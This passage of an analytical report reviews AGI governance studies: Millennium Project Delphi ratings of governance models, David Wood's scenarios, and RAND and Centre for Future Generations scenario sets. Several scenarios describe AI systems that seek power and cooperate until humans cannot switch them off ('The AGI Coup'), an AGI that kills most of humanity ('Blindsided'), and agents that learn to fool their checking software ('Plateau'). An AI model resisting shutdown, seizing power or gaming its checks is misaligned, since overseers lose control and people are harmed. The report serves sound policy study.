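### Phase 2: the Real-Time Delphi

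In the second phase, The Millennium Project turned these ideas into an online questionnaire, open from 15 November to 31 December 2023. 338 people from 65 countries signed in, and 229 of them answered at least one question. (The report gives 113 as the number who answered none, but 338 minus 229 is 109.) A later page, The Millennium Project's *Future AI* (2026), gives 335 participants. Only 179 to 190 people rated each governance model, so neither total is the right base for the results.

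The organisers wanted politicians, lawyers, diplomats and ethicists as well as AI specialists, so they recruited through the Millennium Project's national groups, called nodes, and through other contacts. The project also posted the access code on its website, where any reader could use it. About 39% of the participants came from Europe, 22% from North America, 19% from Latin America, 17% from Asia and 3% from Africa. Of those who stated their gender, 76% were men.

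The published list of participants includes many consultants, academics and professional futurists, along with Russell and at least two science fiction authors. It also includes Glenn and three other members of the nine-person team that ran the AGI study. Four votes among 180 would not change the results much, but many of the other participants came through the project's own network and may already have known its ideas.

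Participants first rated 41 possible requirements for governing AGI and then five governance models, which only partly match Glenn's seven options. The TransInstitution, now assisted by AI systems, and the sharing of work among existing international bodies were kept from his list. The IPCC-like panel became a requirement instead of a model. The supervised computing centres and the decentralised development of AGI were not on Glenn's list of governance models.

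### The five models

The highest-rated model combines a TransInstitution with a set of narrow AI systems. Each system would carry out one function and report continuously to the people in the TransInstitution and in the national agencies. One might check that an AGI always identifies itself as a machine, and another that no unauthorised person has altered it. Participants who liked the model called it realistic, and one expected something like it to be adopted eventually, after a great deal of education for national leaders and the UN. A sceptic asked who the people overseeing the systems would be, and compared the job to one person running air traffic control for the whole world. Another thought narrow systems could track well-defined indicators but couldn't tell whether an AGI had violated an ethical principle.

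In the multi-agency model, a new UN agency for AGI would lead, and the ITU, the WTO and the UN Development Programme would manage some functions. One supporter thought governments would trust this arrangement more than a multi-stakeholder body. Critics found the existing agencies slow, bureaucratic and political. The best objection came from a participant who pointed out that international bodies have struggled to control land mines, drugs, and nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. AGI would be much harder to inspect than any of these.

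Under the decentralised model, AGI would have no owner and no central governing authority. The questionnaire's example was SingularityNET, a platform on which AI systems share data and pass work to one another. Supporters argued that open development keeps AI visible, so that people can respond quickly to harmful uses, and that it prevents a few actors from gaining too much power. An opponent expected a class system among AGIs, with many trustworthy open ones that could do little and a few corporate or government ones with enormous power. Another pointed out that without an owner nobody is accountable. SingularityNET had an interest in this question. Its chief executive was one of the 55, and an editor from the company sat on the project's AGI team.

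The computing-centre model is the chip treaty described earlier, with equal access for every party, and it covers chips for running AI as well as those for training it. The best argument for it came later in the questionnaire, from a participant who wanted to restrict the resources needed to make AGI as the world restricts uranium enrichment. Opponents doubted that companies would give up their profits or that governments would give up their secret projects. They also said that a country outside the treaty could keep building AGI by itself, and that the centres would attract every hacker in the world. One participant thought it was already too late, because anyone with a good gaming computer could develop AI. That is true of small systems, but the treaty concerns only the most powerful chips.

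The fifth model is a UN agency with two divisions, one for AGI and one for narrow AI. The narrow AI division would also cover "frontier models", the most advanced AI systems of the day. A supporter argued that narrow AI systems are tools that governments can regulate as they like, while an AGI would be more like a person whom they should consult. Most of the published comments were critical. The definitions of narrow AI and AGI keep changing, so the divisions would argue over new systems, and one participant thought the distinction would stop mattering once AGI existed. A routine update could move a product from one division to the other, and its developer might have good reasons to deny it.

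### Recalculating the ratings

Participants rated the effectiveness of each model as very high, high, 50/50, low or very low. The Millennium Project ranked the models by the percentage who chose one of the top two ratings. That measure ignores the difference between a lukewarm participant and a hostile one, so it helps to calculate an average as well, with 5 points for "very high" and 1 for "very low". For the TransInstitution this gives

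(5 × 30 + 4 × 60 + 3 × 54 + 2 × 27 + 1 × 8) / 179 = 614 / 179 ≈ 3.43.

| Model | Number of ratings, very high to very low | Total | High or very high, as published | High or very high, from the counts | Low or very low | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransInstitution with narrow AI | 30, 60, 54, 27, 8 | 179 | 51% | 50.3% | 35 | 3.43 |
| UN agency with other international bodies | 25, 60, 54, 33, 12 | 184 | 47% | 46.2% | 45 | 3.29 |
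| Decentralised AGI | 30, 54, 57, 26, 20 | 187 | 45% | 44.9% | 46 | 3.26 |
| Supervised computing centres | 25, 50, 41, 41, 23 | 180 | 42% | 41.7% | 64 | 3.07 |
| UN agency with two divisions | 25, 53, 63, 26, 23 | 190 | 41% | 41.1% | 49 | 3.16 |

The published figures for the first two models are slightly too high because the project added percentages it had already rounded. Correcting them does not change the order, but ranking the models by average rating swaps the last two. The treaty on computing centres divided people and drew the most low ratings, 64 out of 180. The two-division agency mostly left people unsure, and a third of those who rated it chose 50/50.

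The fourth and fifth places would also change on the project's own measure if two of the people who favoured the computing centres had chosen 50/50 instead. Eight such changes would be enough to put the TransInstitution behind the UN agency. Even in a random sample of experts, a share near 50% among 180 people has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. The largest gap in average score, 0.36 points between the TransInstitution and the computing centres, is more than chance would usually produce in random samples of this size. It is therefore reasonable to say these participants preferred the TransInstitution to the computing centres, but much less reasonable to rank the other three models.

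People joined the panel because a node invited them or because they had seen the website, so it was not a random sample. Someone who considers a UN agency absurd is less likely to take the time to rate five models of international governance. Recruiting more people in the same way would reduce the margin of error but not this bias.

The questions were also ambiguous. The questionnaire asked how "effective" each model would be without defining success or describing the circumstances in which the model would operate. A participant could rate the chip treaty high by assuming that every major state had joined, or low by doubting that any would. The comments suggest that people did both. Several supporters of decentralised AGI said that it would happen anyway, which is a forecast rather than evidence that it would be effective. The TransInstitution question combined two proposals, and one participant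 liked the narrow AI systems but doubted that anyone could set up the body itself. Another preferred this model to "the other two", presumably the two just before it in the questionnaire, so the order of the questions may also have affected the answers.

Some of the models could be combined. A UN agency could have two divisions, share its work with the ITU and supervise computing centres. A government choosing between the models would first have to work out which ones conflict.

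### What the participants wanted from any system

The 41 requirements drew stronger agreement. Participants rated each on a scale up to 10, and the Millennium Project reported the percentage who gave it a 9 or 10. The highest share, 75%, was for a requirement that an AGI be unable to disable the human-controlled off-switch on itself or another AGI, or otherwise prevent human intervention. A requirement that an AGI always identify itself as AI received 74%, and a ban on unauthorised people or machines operating or changing it received 73%. The ability to switch off an AGI that breaks its operating rules, both manually and automatically, received 70%, followed by a ban on subliminal or psychological manipulation at 68%.

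Even the off-switch had critics, who objected that switching off an AGI could kill patients in a hospital that depends on it, and that an attacker could use the switch as a weapon. One participant suggested switching off individual modules instead of the whole system.

Some ideas the project favoured received low ratings. Only 29% gave a 9 or a 10 to building continuous auditing software into every AGI, which Glenn had considered essential. Learning from the verification systems of the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties came last, with 28%. Both are still among the report's recommendations, as is respecting Asimov's fictional three laws of robotics. That idea received a 9 or a 10 from 60% of those who rated it, though one participant objected that Asimov himself had repeatedly shown how badly the laws work.

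Participants seem to have used the scale differently. One liked the idea of UN software in every AGI but gave it a 7 because they did not think anyone could achieve it. Another gave a 10 to the warning signs of superintelligence, hoping that a high score would start more discussion of them. An average or a percentage cannot separate these tactical votes from judgements of importance.

The questions about requirements covered only nonmilitary AGI. Several participants asked how a civilian agency could restrain armed forces or prevent an arms race, even though 66% rated a UN agency's ability to deter one at 9 or 10. Another expected AGI to come first from unregulated military research and concluded that no UN agency would be effective. The ratings cannot settle whether such an agency would work, because they do not cover who builds AGI first or how rival governments respond. The Millennium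 Project left those questions to the Phase 3 scenarios.

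## Five scenarios to 2035 by five authors, 2024–2026

For Phase 3 of the Millennium Project's study, Ben Goertzel, Mariana Todorova, David Wood, José Cordeiro and Jerome Glenn each wrote one scenario about the governance of AGI up to 2035. Unlike the Delphi participants, a scenario writer has to decide who sets up an agency, which countries and companies stay outside it, and what happens when a country or company cheats.

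### From fifteen scenarios to five

The project had first planned a larger and more systematic set. Glenn's *SFF Org funding long form* (2021), an application to the Survival and Flourishing Fund for $1,076,250, proposed three scenarios of two to three pages for every governance model: one in which the model had mixed success, one in which people lost control of AI, and one that described a plausible success. Five models would give 15 scenarios. A steering committee would review them, a second Real-Time Delphi would deal with whatever the committee could not resolve, and the writers would then revise the scenarios.

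Glenn allowed 90 working days for the first drafts, six for each scenario. With the reviews, the second Delphi and the rewriting, the 15 scenarios would have cost $230,000 before overheads. The previous year, the project had a total budget of about $50,000 and an all-volunteer staff, so a lack of money may explain why the number of scenarios fell to five.

The Millennium Project (2024) announced on 26 July that Phase 3 had begun, with initial drafts of five scenarios ranging from failure to success. It had closed the Phase 2 survey but was still preparing the survey report. All five authors already had roles in the project. Glenn runs it, Todorova chairs its Bulgarian node, Cordeiro chairs its Venezuelan node and Wood co-chairs its British node. Goertzel was on the steering committee that Glenn had proposed in 2021. Todorova also represents Bulgaria on AI at UNESCO and sat on Glenn's UN panel.

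The scenarios then took two years to publish. The Millennium Project's *Transition from Artificial Narrow (ANI) to Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Governance* (2025) listed them as complete. The project describes them as in peer review on its page about the three phases, but doesn't name the reviewers. Its *2025 Planning Meeting*, a summary of a meeting in Dubai that November, calls them "2050 scenarios", which is probably a mistake, since the project's announcements of Phase 3 all give 2035.

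The Millennium Project (2026) released the finished report, *Future AI–AGI: Issues, Governance, Scenarios*, on 15 August. Its 169 pages cover the 55 experts' views, the proposed rules and governance models, and the five scenarios. Glenn is the lead author.

### Wood's account of a failure

Wood's *Dateline* (2024) appeared on his blog on 9 June, nearly seven weeks before the project announced its drafts. It was probably an early version of his Phase 3 scenario, since it has the same subject and looks back from 1 January 2036, the day after the project's horizon. The reviewers may have asked for changes since then.

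The narrator is an AI system that survived because it was not connected to other electronics. It looks back at how humanity died out, starting with real events that people failed to learn from. In 1995 the Aum Shinrikyo cult, which had recruited graduates of Japan's best universities, killed at least 13 people with poison gas in the Tokyo subway. The cult had wanted to do far more harm but lacked the skill, and Wood warns that capable AI could supply it. In 2017 North Korean hackers released the WannaCry ransomware, which hit up to 300,000 computers in 150 countries and behaved in ways its makers had not expected. Two Boeing 737 Max crashes killed 346 people after faulty sensors led the flight software to push the aircraft's nose down. In Wood's account, American regulators had approved the design despite safety concerns because they did not want an American company to lose to foreign competitors.

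In the story's future, convincing fake audio and video help elect leaders who care little about the long term and despise the UN. In 2028 terrorists cause a pandemic that kills nearly a billion people. Researchers again present a second EU AI Act, which lawmakers had drafted in 2026 but never put into force, and even dictators ask AI safety experts for advice. The leaders dislike the advice and return to their flatterers, and the act still does not take effect. In 2029 a cult almost starts a nuclear war. An AI system belonging to another country's state-sponsored organisation stops it at the last minute and publishes its findings, but most governments refuse to believe hackers from that country.

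By then diplomacy has failed. Around the time of the real AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, campaigners object that governments are worrying about hypothetical future systems while existing ones discriminate against minorities and take people's jobs. In the spring of 2025 the UN holds a huge assembly called "AI: the people decide". One delegate after another declares that they support justice and oppose bias, and hardly anybody discusses the next generation of AI. The assembly agrees only to token human oversight of AI connected to nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

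Wood blames much of this on "accelerationists", people who want superintelligence as soon as possible. They encourage the campaign about present harms to draw attention away from future ones. They borrow their tactics from the fossil fuel industry. First they call the danger science fiction, then they promise that people will solve any problems as they arise, and finally they tell anyone still worried to stop using AI. Wood may be too hard on the campaigners, even though he presents them as well-meaning. Independent audits, for example, could detect a biased lending system as well as a dangerous frontier model, so an assembly would not have to choose between the two concerns.

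He also thinks it was a mistake to make different groups responsible for the safety of narrow and general AI. A narrow system can adopt subgoals that surprise its operators and can cause a catastrophe if vital infrastructure depends on it. The two-division UN agency from the Phase 2 survey would have this problem even if everyone agreed which division each system belonged to.

Researchers, sympathetic officials and some employees of AI companies eventually form a "global coalition for safe superintelligence". They persuade politicians to sign three pledges:

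- AI should never have complete control of dangerous weapons.
- An independent licensing body should audit advanced AI systems before their release.
- Work should continue on remote off-switches that nobody can tamper with.

These are popular ideas, and a protected off-switch ranked first among the requirements in the Delphi. In Wood's story, the pledges fail for reasons that the Delphi rating does not measure. Many politicians sign without much interest, and governments ignore violations unless it suits them to complain. The coalition also leaves out several secretive developers, who lie about what they are building and have far more money than the coalition.

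After the near-war of 2029, the coalition hopes that society will finally change course, but the accelerationists decide that they must build superintelligence before a cult does. Then the climate shifts abruptly, farming collapses in many regions, and people demand that AI systems design a way to reverse the change. The coalition warns that the systems may not have enough data to do this safely. Some regions benefit from the attempts, while others suffer unprecedented droughts and floods. Meanwhile, the cult obtains an unfinished superintelligent system, and when the accelerationists hear of the cult's plans, they abandon what remains of their safety work. The climate dispute turns into a war, nuclear weapons connected to faulty AI systems launch unexpectedly, and no humans survive.

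In Wood's scenario, one of the secretive developers wins the race to superintelligence, but he never describes what its system does. The immediate cause of extinction is a war between countries whose weapons depend on badly built software. So an agency that had kept superintelligence out of the wrong hands might not have prevented the extinction, but governments that kept the first pledge might have.

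### Where governance could have changed the outcome

The text ends with a message to the humans of 2024, which includes 14 remedies. Wood does not match the remedies to particular events, so the table pairs the story's main turning points with the remedies that seem closest.

| Turning point | What goes wrong | Nearest remedies on Wood's list |
|---|---|---|
| UN assembly, 2025 | Delegates avoid the subject of future AI | Involve people who would rather not discuss superintelligence; offer a positive vision of safe AI instead of restrictions from above |
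| After the pandemic, 2028 | Leaders reject the experts' advice and the EU law lapses | Agree on warning signs and act on them; find ways to update regulations faster |
| The coalition's pledges | Nobody enforces them and the secretive developers stay outside | Develop auditing and monitoring tools ahead of more powerful AI; use rewards as well as penalties |
| After the near-war, 2029 | Governments distrust the only witness | Share key information about safety as a public good |
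| The final war | Weapons depend on faulty AI | Build several layers of defence |

Agreeing on warning signs in advance would probably help most in 2028, when the public is frightened, a draft law exists, and leaders are asking for advice but are still free to ignore it. Governments could have agreed in 2025, for example, that any AI-assisted attack above a certain number of deaths would suspend the training of larger systems until inspectors had reported. A leader who preferred to listen to flatterers would then have had to break an agreement rather than just not make one. Some of the leaders in the story would have broken it anyway, but others might have found that embarrassing or politically damaging.

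The secretive developers are harder to deal with. Better monitoring tools might reveal a hidden project, but somebody would still need the right to inspect it and the power to close it. Wood's list contains no treaty, inspectorate or limit on computer chips. In an appendix for people who want to write their own scenarios, he says comprehensive governance will probably grow gradually from simple beginnings rather than come out of one large negotiation. He also thinks even bad actors will sometimes respond to a mixture of argument, money and emotional appeal. This may be realistic about diplomacy, but it does not explain how a gradual system would catch up with developers who are already ahead of it.

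Another remedy is for researchers to find out which features of superintelligent AI create the greatest risks and try to leave them out. For instance, a system might find cures for deadly diseases without being able to reason about everything. Wood also wants narrow AI systems to help design and oversee superintelligence, a proposal close to the highest-rated model in Phase 2. The remaining remedies are mostly education, open-mindedness and the study of more scenarios.

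Wood set out to write a scenario in which governance fails, so it does not show that failure is likely. He calls it "self-unfulfilling", meaning he hopes readers will act on the warning and prevent the events. When a reader complained that it was bleak, he replied that the remedies and the appendix were meant to suggest ways out.

### Four earlier endings

Four months earlier, in *Cautionary tales and a ray of hope* (Wood, 2024), he had written four much shorter stories about the transition to AGI. Three end in catastrophe, and in the fourth the transition succeeds.

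| Story | When it ends | Who builds AGI | Institution | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Too little too late" | About 2028 | Nobody; a large technology company has a "pre-AGI" | A second EU AI Act that never takes effect | Terrorists misuse AI and humanity dies out |
| "Paved with good intentions" | 2025 | Nobody; a Middle Eastern power has a "proto-AGI" | A UN assembly that discusses other matters | Nuclear war |
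| "Blindsided" | No date | A global licensing authority | The same authority | The AGI kills almost everyone |
| "The narrow corridor" | Left open | Not stated | An international declaration, applied by many public bodies | AI advises and humans decide |

In every story, events either produce the institutions or fail to. Wood does not define AGI, and his minimum test of success is human survival. In two of the stories, the catastrophe comes before anyone has built AGI, so a government that prepared only for AGI would have been too late.

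"Blindsided" depicts something like the supervised-computing model in practice. An alarming scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio persuades governments to create a Global Authority for Frontier AI Models. Only holders of its licence may build next-generation systems or have the chips needed for them. China, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia join, along with the main Western countries. The authority's experts decide by consensus, and government representatives must approve their decisions.

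The authority also secretly runs its own AGI project, modelled on the Manhattan Project, because its members fear that the states they have excluded will build AGI first. Spies pass the designs to two outside groups, which overtake the authority by skipping safety checks. The authority responds with nuclear strikes on their sites and cuts its own safety checks to save time. The strikes kill hundreds of thousands of people but fail, because the two projects belong to a much larger network. The authority then finishes a badly designed AGI, which is disgusted by the strikes and wipes out 99.99% of humanity.

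"The narrow corridor" also starts with Bengio's report. At first, world leaders only sign a bland statement. Then an unknown party uses AI-generated propaganda to take the lead in a British general election, despite policies that almost nobody had supported before. A few days before the vote, someone uses the same system to spread counter-messages, and voters change their minds. Shocked, governments meet in Paris and adopt a Universal Declaration of AI Safety. It commits them to openness, honest experiments, monitoring that everyone can trust, penalties for endangering lives, and sharing AI's benefits. The last commitment does most to win public support. National and international bodies apply the declaration without a world government, while courts, journalists, academics, opposition parties and election monitors keep watch on them.

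The success depends on a good deal of luck. The warning is frightening enough to unite the world but does almost no lasting damage. Two hostile states refuse to sign at first. One gives in after somebody changes its leader's mind with a version of the propaganda software tailored to him. In the other, the leader's subordinates get rid of him. Using the software this way is hard to reconcile with a declaration that promises authentic communication, or with the ban on psychological manipulation that many Delphi participants wanted.

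Some readers doubted that countries would ever agree. One pointed out that people had disagreed about nearly everything about Covid-19. Wood answered that he expected global agreement rather than global government. He expected it to start small, with many separate bodies doing the monitoring, as voters, courts and the press do in a democracy.

"Blindsided" and "The narrow corridor" have the same author and begin with the same report, so they make a better comparison than two stories by different people. Wood gives "Blindsided" the subtitle "The limitations of centralization", but the authority in it fails mainly because it excludes some states, works in secret and tries to build AGI itself. A central agency could avoid all three, but Wood did not write a story about one that does. "The narrow corridor", the successful scenario, changes all of these conditions at once and adds a timely public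 scare, so a reader cannot tell which change made the difference.

The June scenario combines the first two February stories, moves several of their events to later dates, and adds the coalition and its pledges. It includes neither a licensing authority nor the successful ending.

### What the project says about the other four

In its announcements, the Millennium Project names the other four authors and gives the 2035 horizon, but does not describe the plots, including who builds AGI, which institution governs it and how each story ends. It also does not explain how each author judges success. On the study's page, it describes AGI as AI that could match or exceed human performance across most cognitive domains, but does not say whether all five authors used that definition.

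The description of the set as running from failure to success implies that at least one story ends well, but does not identify whose. Glenn's public comments do not show whether it is his. The Millennium Project's *Global AGI governance and the synthetic society* (2026) summarises a July interview in which he discussed quiet moves towards a US–China regulatory agreement and argued that signs of superintelligence were already appearing. These are his views of the present, and his scenario may or may not include such an agreement.

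The Millennium Project has not announced that the five scenarios test the five governance models from Phase 2, and Wood's June story does not show any of those models in operation. The project's *AGI Impacts on Social Coherence by 2035* lists "five global governance models of AGI by 2035" as the result of the last phase, but this apparently refers to the scenarios.

### One author for each scenario

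Having one person write each scenario has some advantages. Readers know whose views they are disputing, and the author can follow one chain of causes from start to finish. A single author can also take a position that a committee would probably have softened, such as Wood's claim that good intentions about bias and jobs helped doom humanity.

In "The narrow corridor", however, the author decides what every side does, whereas a treaty in *Intelligence Rising* needed the consent of opposing players. Someone playing the hostile leader would probably have asked what his country stood to gain, and might have stayed out. Peer reviewers can object to a weak step like this one, but only once the draft is finished, while an opposing player can change the story as it develops.

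The scenarios are also difficult to compare. Suppose each author had used a different governance model, and a panel scored how well each story ended. If Story A scored 8 and Story B scored 3, the model in A might be better by five points, or the two models might be equally good and A's author more hopeful. With only one story for each author and each model, the panel could not separate the effect of the model from that of the author.

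Asking all five authors to write about all five models would solve this, but it would take 25 stories. Ten could be enough if each author wrote about two models. The first would take Models 1 and 2, the second Models 2 and 3, and so on, with the fifth taking Models 5 and 1. An author's general optimism raises the scores of both their stories, so it cancels out when the panel subtracts one score from the other. If the first author's Model 2 story scored two points higher than their Model 1 story, and the second author's Model 3 story scored one point lower than their Model 2 story, the panel would place Model 3 one point above Model 1. The scores would still measure only what the authors found plausible. The method also fails if an author favours a particular model. Goertzel, for example, runs a company that would gain from decentralised AGI.

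The 2021 plan would instead have shown each governance model in a success, a failure and a mixed case, so readers could have seen what had to change for the same model to fail. If one team had written all 15 scenarios, differences in outlook between authors would have mattered much less. The scenarios could not have shown which models were more likely to succeed, since each model would have succeeded once, but the plan included a steering committee to assess the models afterwards and a second Delphi to test the scenarios. The project's public accounts of Phase 3 mention peer review but neither of these steps.

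Wood's stories show how much an author carries over from one scenario to the next. A small group of fanatics causes the disaster in two of the February stories and contributes to it in the June one. Three of the four February stories have their opening or turning point in Britain. An author in Beijing would probably have started somewhere else. The steering committee that Glenn proposed in 2021 included Zhouying Jin of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, but none of the project's Asian nodes supplied a scenario author. Five writers are too few to represent the world in any case. Readers can allow for Wood's habits because he published several stories, but they can't do so for an author who published only one.

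### The 2026 Delphi on social coherence

The agenda for the project's Dubai meeting in November 2025, *Planning Committee Hybrid Meeting* (The Millennium Project, 2025), lists a possible next study on alternative futures for social structures in 2050. By the autumn of 2026, the project had started a Real-Time Delphi on a related subject. Its question, which Wood gave on 12 October in *AGI and Social Coherence* (2026), is how people can make it more likely that AGI will strengthen social coherence by 2035 rather than weaken it.

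The Millennium Project chose the subject because it had found little detailed research on how AGI might affect social coherence, apart from work on unemployment. The subject also fits Wood's June scenario, in which fake news and weakened institutions leave people unable to agree on a response to any of the warnings. In that scenario the loss of trust comes first and makes AI harder to govern, whereas the Delphi is mainly about the effect of AGI on society. The Delphi question also assumes that AGI will exist by 2035. Participants who expect it much later will have to decide whether to answer as if they were wrong, so two people who agree about everything else could give different answers.

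Wood publicised the survey in the London Futurists newsletter, so at least some of the participants will again be people who already follow the subject. One subscriber, Bruce Lloyd, asked whether the world's best AI systems should also take part. He sent Wood 13 slides on the question, which a Google AI tool had produced from the answers of ten AI models. The slides may contain useful ideas, but developers train these models on much of the same text, so the models may agree because they share sources. Counting them as ten independent participants in a Delphi could make a common opinion look better supported than it is.

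The Millennium Project plans to produce alternative scenarios of social coherence in 2035, together with actions to prevent further fragmentation, according to its *Current Activities*. The work builds partly on an earlier study, *Work/Technology 2050*, for which the project wrote three detailed scenarios and held 29 national workshops on the issues they raised. Researchers reduced the actions identified in the workshops to 90, which an international panel then assessed. Because people in many countries responded to the same three scenarios, the project could compare their answers without first having to compare the work of five authors.

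## Scenario sets written for policymakers, 2025–2026

Three organisations wrote scenario sets for officials before the Millennium Project published its five scenarios in August 2026. RAND announced one on 8 July 2025, and the Centre for Future Generations dated another 10 July. The Government Office for Science published the third in June 2026. Teams wrote all three, so they depend less on one author's outlook than Wood's stories do. But each team built its scenarios around a few variables, and the choice of variables strongly influenced which institutions appear in them.

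### RAND's eight outcomes

Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (RAND report RRA3034-2), assume that AGI is possible and will transform the world, and ask which countries would gain power from it. RAND introduced the report in a newsletter item, *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025). The report defines AGI as powerful AI that can perform any intellectual task that humans can, which is stricter than METR's definition because it allows no exceptions. The scenarios have no end year.

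The method draws on assumption-based planning, which RAND analysts described in 1993. Planners list a plan's assumptions and then look for signposts, which are early signs that an assumption is failing. After reviewing the literature, Pavel and colleagues drafted scenarios, tested them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and writers on geopolitics, including former policymakers, and revised them. They looked for the futures with the largest effects rather than the most likely ones, since even a small chance of catastrophe may call for a response. Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that the scenarios may give too much weight to technical matters because most of the interviewees were AI experts.

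The drafts interviewees saw were mainly about how well governance worked. In one, strict controls made AGI safe enough to start a "New Renaissance". In another, fear of AGI stopped its development. In the rest, governance failed, and power passed to AGI, to one country or coalition, or to a chaotic mixture of non-state actors. The published scenarios are instead organised by who gains power, and only "The Corked Bottle" kept its name.

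| | The United States gains | Its adversaries gain | Both lose power | AGI development halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several actors race | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One actor leads | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

The columns in this grid are outcomes, whereas the foreign ministry's grid, discussed earlier, crossed two uncertainties and left the outcomes open. The writers therefore knew how each story had to end and looked for assumptions that would produce that ending. Pavel and colleagues say they designed the scenarios to demonstrate that centralisation is crucial in determining who gains, but the grid cannot demonstrate this because both rows contain the same four outcomes. Comparing the two scenarios in each column is more useful, because it shows which other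 assumptions the writers had to change.

In "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads", companies and laboratories in the United States, Europe, China and Japan develop AGI. AGI helps defenders about as much as attackers, so Washington can safely share it with its allies. The allies adopt it quickly, regulate it in similar ways on both sides of the Atlantic, and deny chips and data to China and Russia. In "The New '90s", AI is much better at finding security holes than at fixing them. The American government therefore takes direct control of development, in close partnership with companies, and foreign developers fall more than a year behind. The balance between attack and defence affects how tightly Washington controls the technology, but America gains in both scenarios. In their discussion of the coalition, Pavel and colleagues admit that a lead might be worth little if countries that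 follow quickly get most of the benefits.

China gains for different reasons in "Cold War 2" and "Authoritarian Advantage". In "Cold War 2", AGI is so expensive that only large companies and states can build it, and the United States and China reach about the same level. Each tries to lock other countries into using its systems. Pavel and colleagues count this as a gain for China because the United States loses its clear economic and military lead, though Chinese readers might see it as a draw. In "Authoritarian Advantage", AGI is particularly useful to dictators because it identifies dissidents with near-perfect accuracy and gives rulers the honest advice that frightened subordinates do not. The United States struggles with unemployment, disinformation and the cost of doing without Chinese factories. This scenario is in the one-actor row, but China wins mainly by putting AGI to use faster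 than anyone else, which it could do even if several countries had built AGI.

Both powers lose only if AGI is very cheap or very hard to control. In "The Wild Frontier", it is cheap. Export controls fail, thieves steal some models, developers publish others, and states exhaust themselves dealing with criminals, political radicals and reckless companies that all have AGI. In "The AGI Coup", only a few rich companies can build it, but they rush, and their systems learn to seek power. The systems cooperate and become so essential that people cannot turn them off, even after noticing that they are misbehaving. Relying on AGI as an honest adviser, as in "Authoritarian Advantage", would be dangerous in this scenario.

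The scenarios in the last column are the least convincing. In "The Corked Bottle", an AI malfunction damages critical infrastructure, and governments sign a treaty that restricts AGI development and opens their data centres to international monitors. The United States and China sign the treaty but cheat, as players usually did in *Intelligence Rising*, so development only slows. In "Mushroom Cloud Computing", China fears that the American lead and the denial of advanced chips will weaken it permanently. Pavel and colleagues compare its position to Japan's before Pearl Harbor. China may threaten Taiwan, and the conflict could escalate out of control, but the scenario stops there without explaining how the war would end AGI development.

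The measure of success throughout is U.S. power relative to other countries. Pavel and colleagues considered another outcome, in which the United States and its adversaries both gain at the expense of everyone else, but merged it into the first two columns. That outcome might matter most to a government in Brazil or Kenya.

The two axes draw attention to export controls, alliances and partnerships between government and industry, because these affect how many actors can build AGI and which of them gain an advantage. The treaty in "The Corked Bottle", the only agreement between rivals, is an outcome of the story and depends on the accident happening early enough for governments to act. None of the eight scenarios includes a UN agency or an international body that builds AGI, although the definition of centralised development allows for a small coalition.

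In their conclusion, Pavel and colleagues cite the scenario "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads" as evidence that successful governance depends on trust between major powers. But the coalition in that scenario succeeds by keeping the inputs needed to build AGI from China, so the scenario illustrates, at most, the value of trust among allies.

### Five scenarios from two variables

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* sorts its scenarios by how fast AI progresses and how centralised its development is. Progress is fast if AI-automated research leads to fully autonomous, general-purpose agents, and gradual if it levels off and developers turn to narrower products. Development is centralised if a single actor dominates and decentralised if several compete. These variables have four combinations, but there are five scenarios: "Plateau", "Big AI", "Diplomacy", "Arms Race"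 and "Take-off".

The two variables, speed and concentration, are mainly a guide for readers. The scenarios came from the nine yes-or-no parameters described earlier. "Plateau" and "Big AI" are the gradual worlds. The other three are fast and differ in ways that neither variable captures. In "Arms Race", the American and Chinese governments back rival projects. In "Diplomacy", a serious AI incident sharply slows the growth of training runs. A two-by-two grid of speed and concentration leaves out relations between governments, so it could not have distinguished these two scenarios.

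The Centre for Future Generations explains four of the rules that its staff used to cut down the 512 combinations.

- If AI research is not automated, they dropped cases in which nobody knows how to align very capable systems, since the systems would be less dangerous anyway.
- They also ruled out a state-backed US–China race without automated research.
- Powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had to come with large-scale misuse. The staff thought harmless open models plausible but less relevant to policy.
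- Without a multilateral agreement, one developer could not be a year ahead of all others while the leading American developer was less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one.

Together these rules leave 5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210 combinations. The three parameters for automated research, alignment and the arms race can combine in 5 ways, the three for the front-runner, the American lead and the agreement in 7, and the two for open models and misuse in 3. None of the rules affects the parameter for useful AI agents, which has 2 possible values. The staff therefore had to exclude more combinations and group similar ones to reach about ten narratives.

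Two of the rules exclude worlds that RAND's team took seriously. If the staff applied their definitions literally, the rule about front-runners would exclude a world in which a Chinese developer is a year ahead of everyone else, because an American developer that is behind is also "less than 1 year ahead". The rule about races excludes a contest in which governments only believe that AI is about to become decisive. In "Mushroom Cloud Computing", Pavel and colleagues expect such a belief to be enough to start a conflict, whatever AGI can do. Their argument is better, because a government that waited for proof of automated research could fall too far behind to catch up.

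Some scenarios share their early years word for word until a distinctive event separates them. Each of the five then splits into two endings, making ten in all. Some of these splits did not come from the parameters. The first draft of "Arms Race" assumed that rivalry would lead to acute conflict. Reviewers thought a long and careful standoff was also plausible, so the Centre kept both as endings. After Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, released competitive open-weight models, the Centre added an ending to "Take-off" with more developers around the world.

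The Centre counts AI research as automated when AI agents could make it at least three times faster, whether or not anyone uses them for this. It does not use AGI as a dividing line. The "Plateau" story ends in 2029, but some of the Centre's projections continue to 2032. Its graphs of the computing power used in the largest training runs and of AI's performance on research tasks are based on the stories, so they are not separate evidence for the stories. The Centre sets no single test of success and leaves readers to decide which endings they would prefer.

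### One scenario and its two endings

In "Plateau", developers start to run out of high-quality text for training. They instead train agents by trial and error, using software to check the results, but the agents often learn to fool the software. A trade war and a threatened recession make investors cautious, and European developers begin to catch up. Countries agree on a voluntary biosecurity framework through the OECD. By 2027, talk of an AI arms race has faded because defence analysts no longer expect AI to give anyone a decisive military advantage.

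Then FrontierAI, a fictional company that most people consider the leader, starts one last training run with five times the computing power used to train any public model. Both endings follow from the result of that run.

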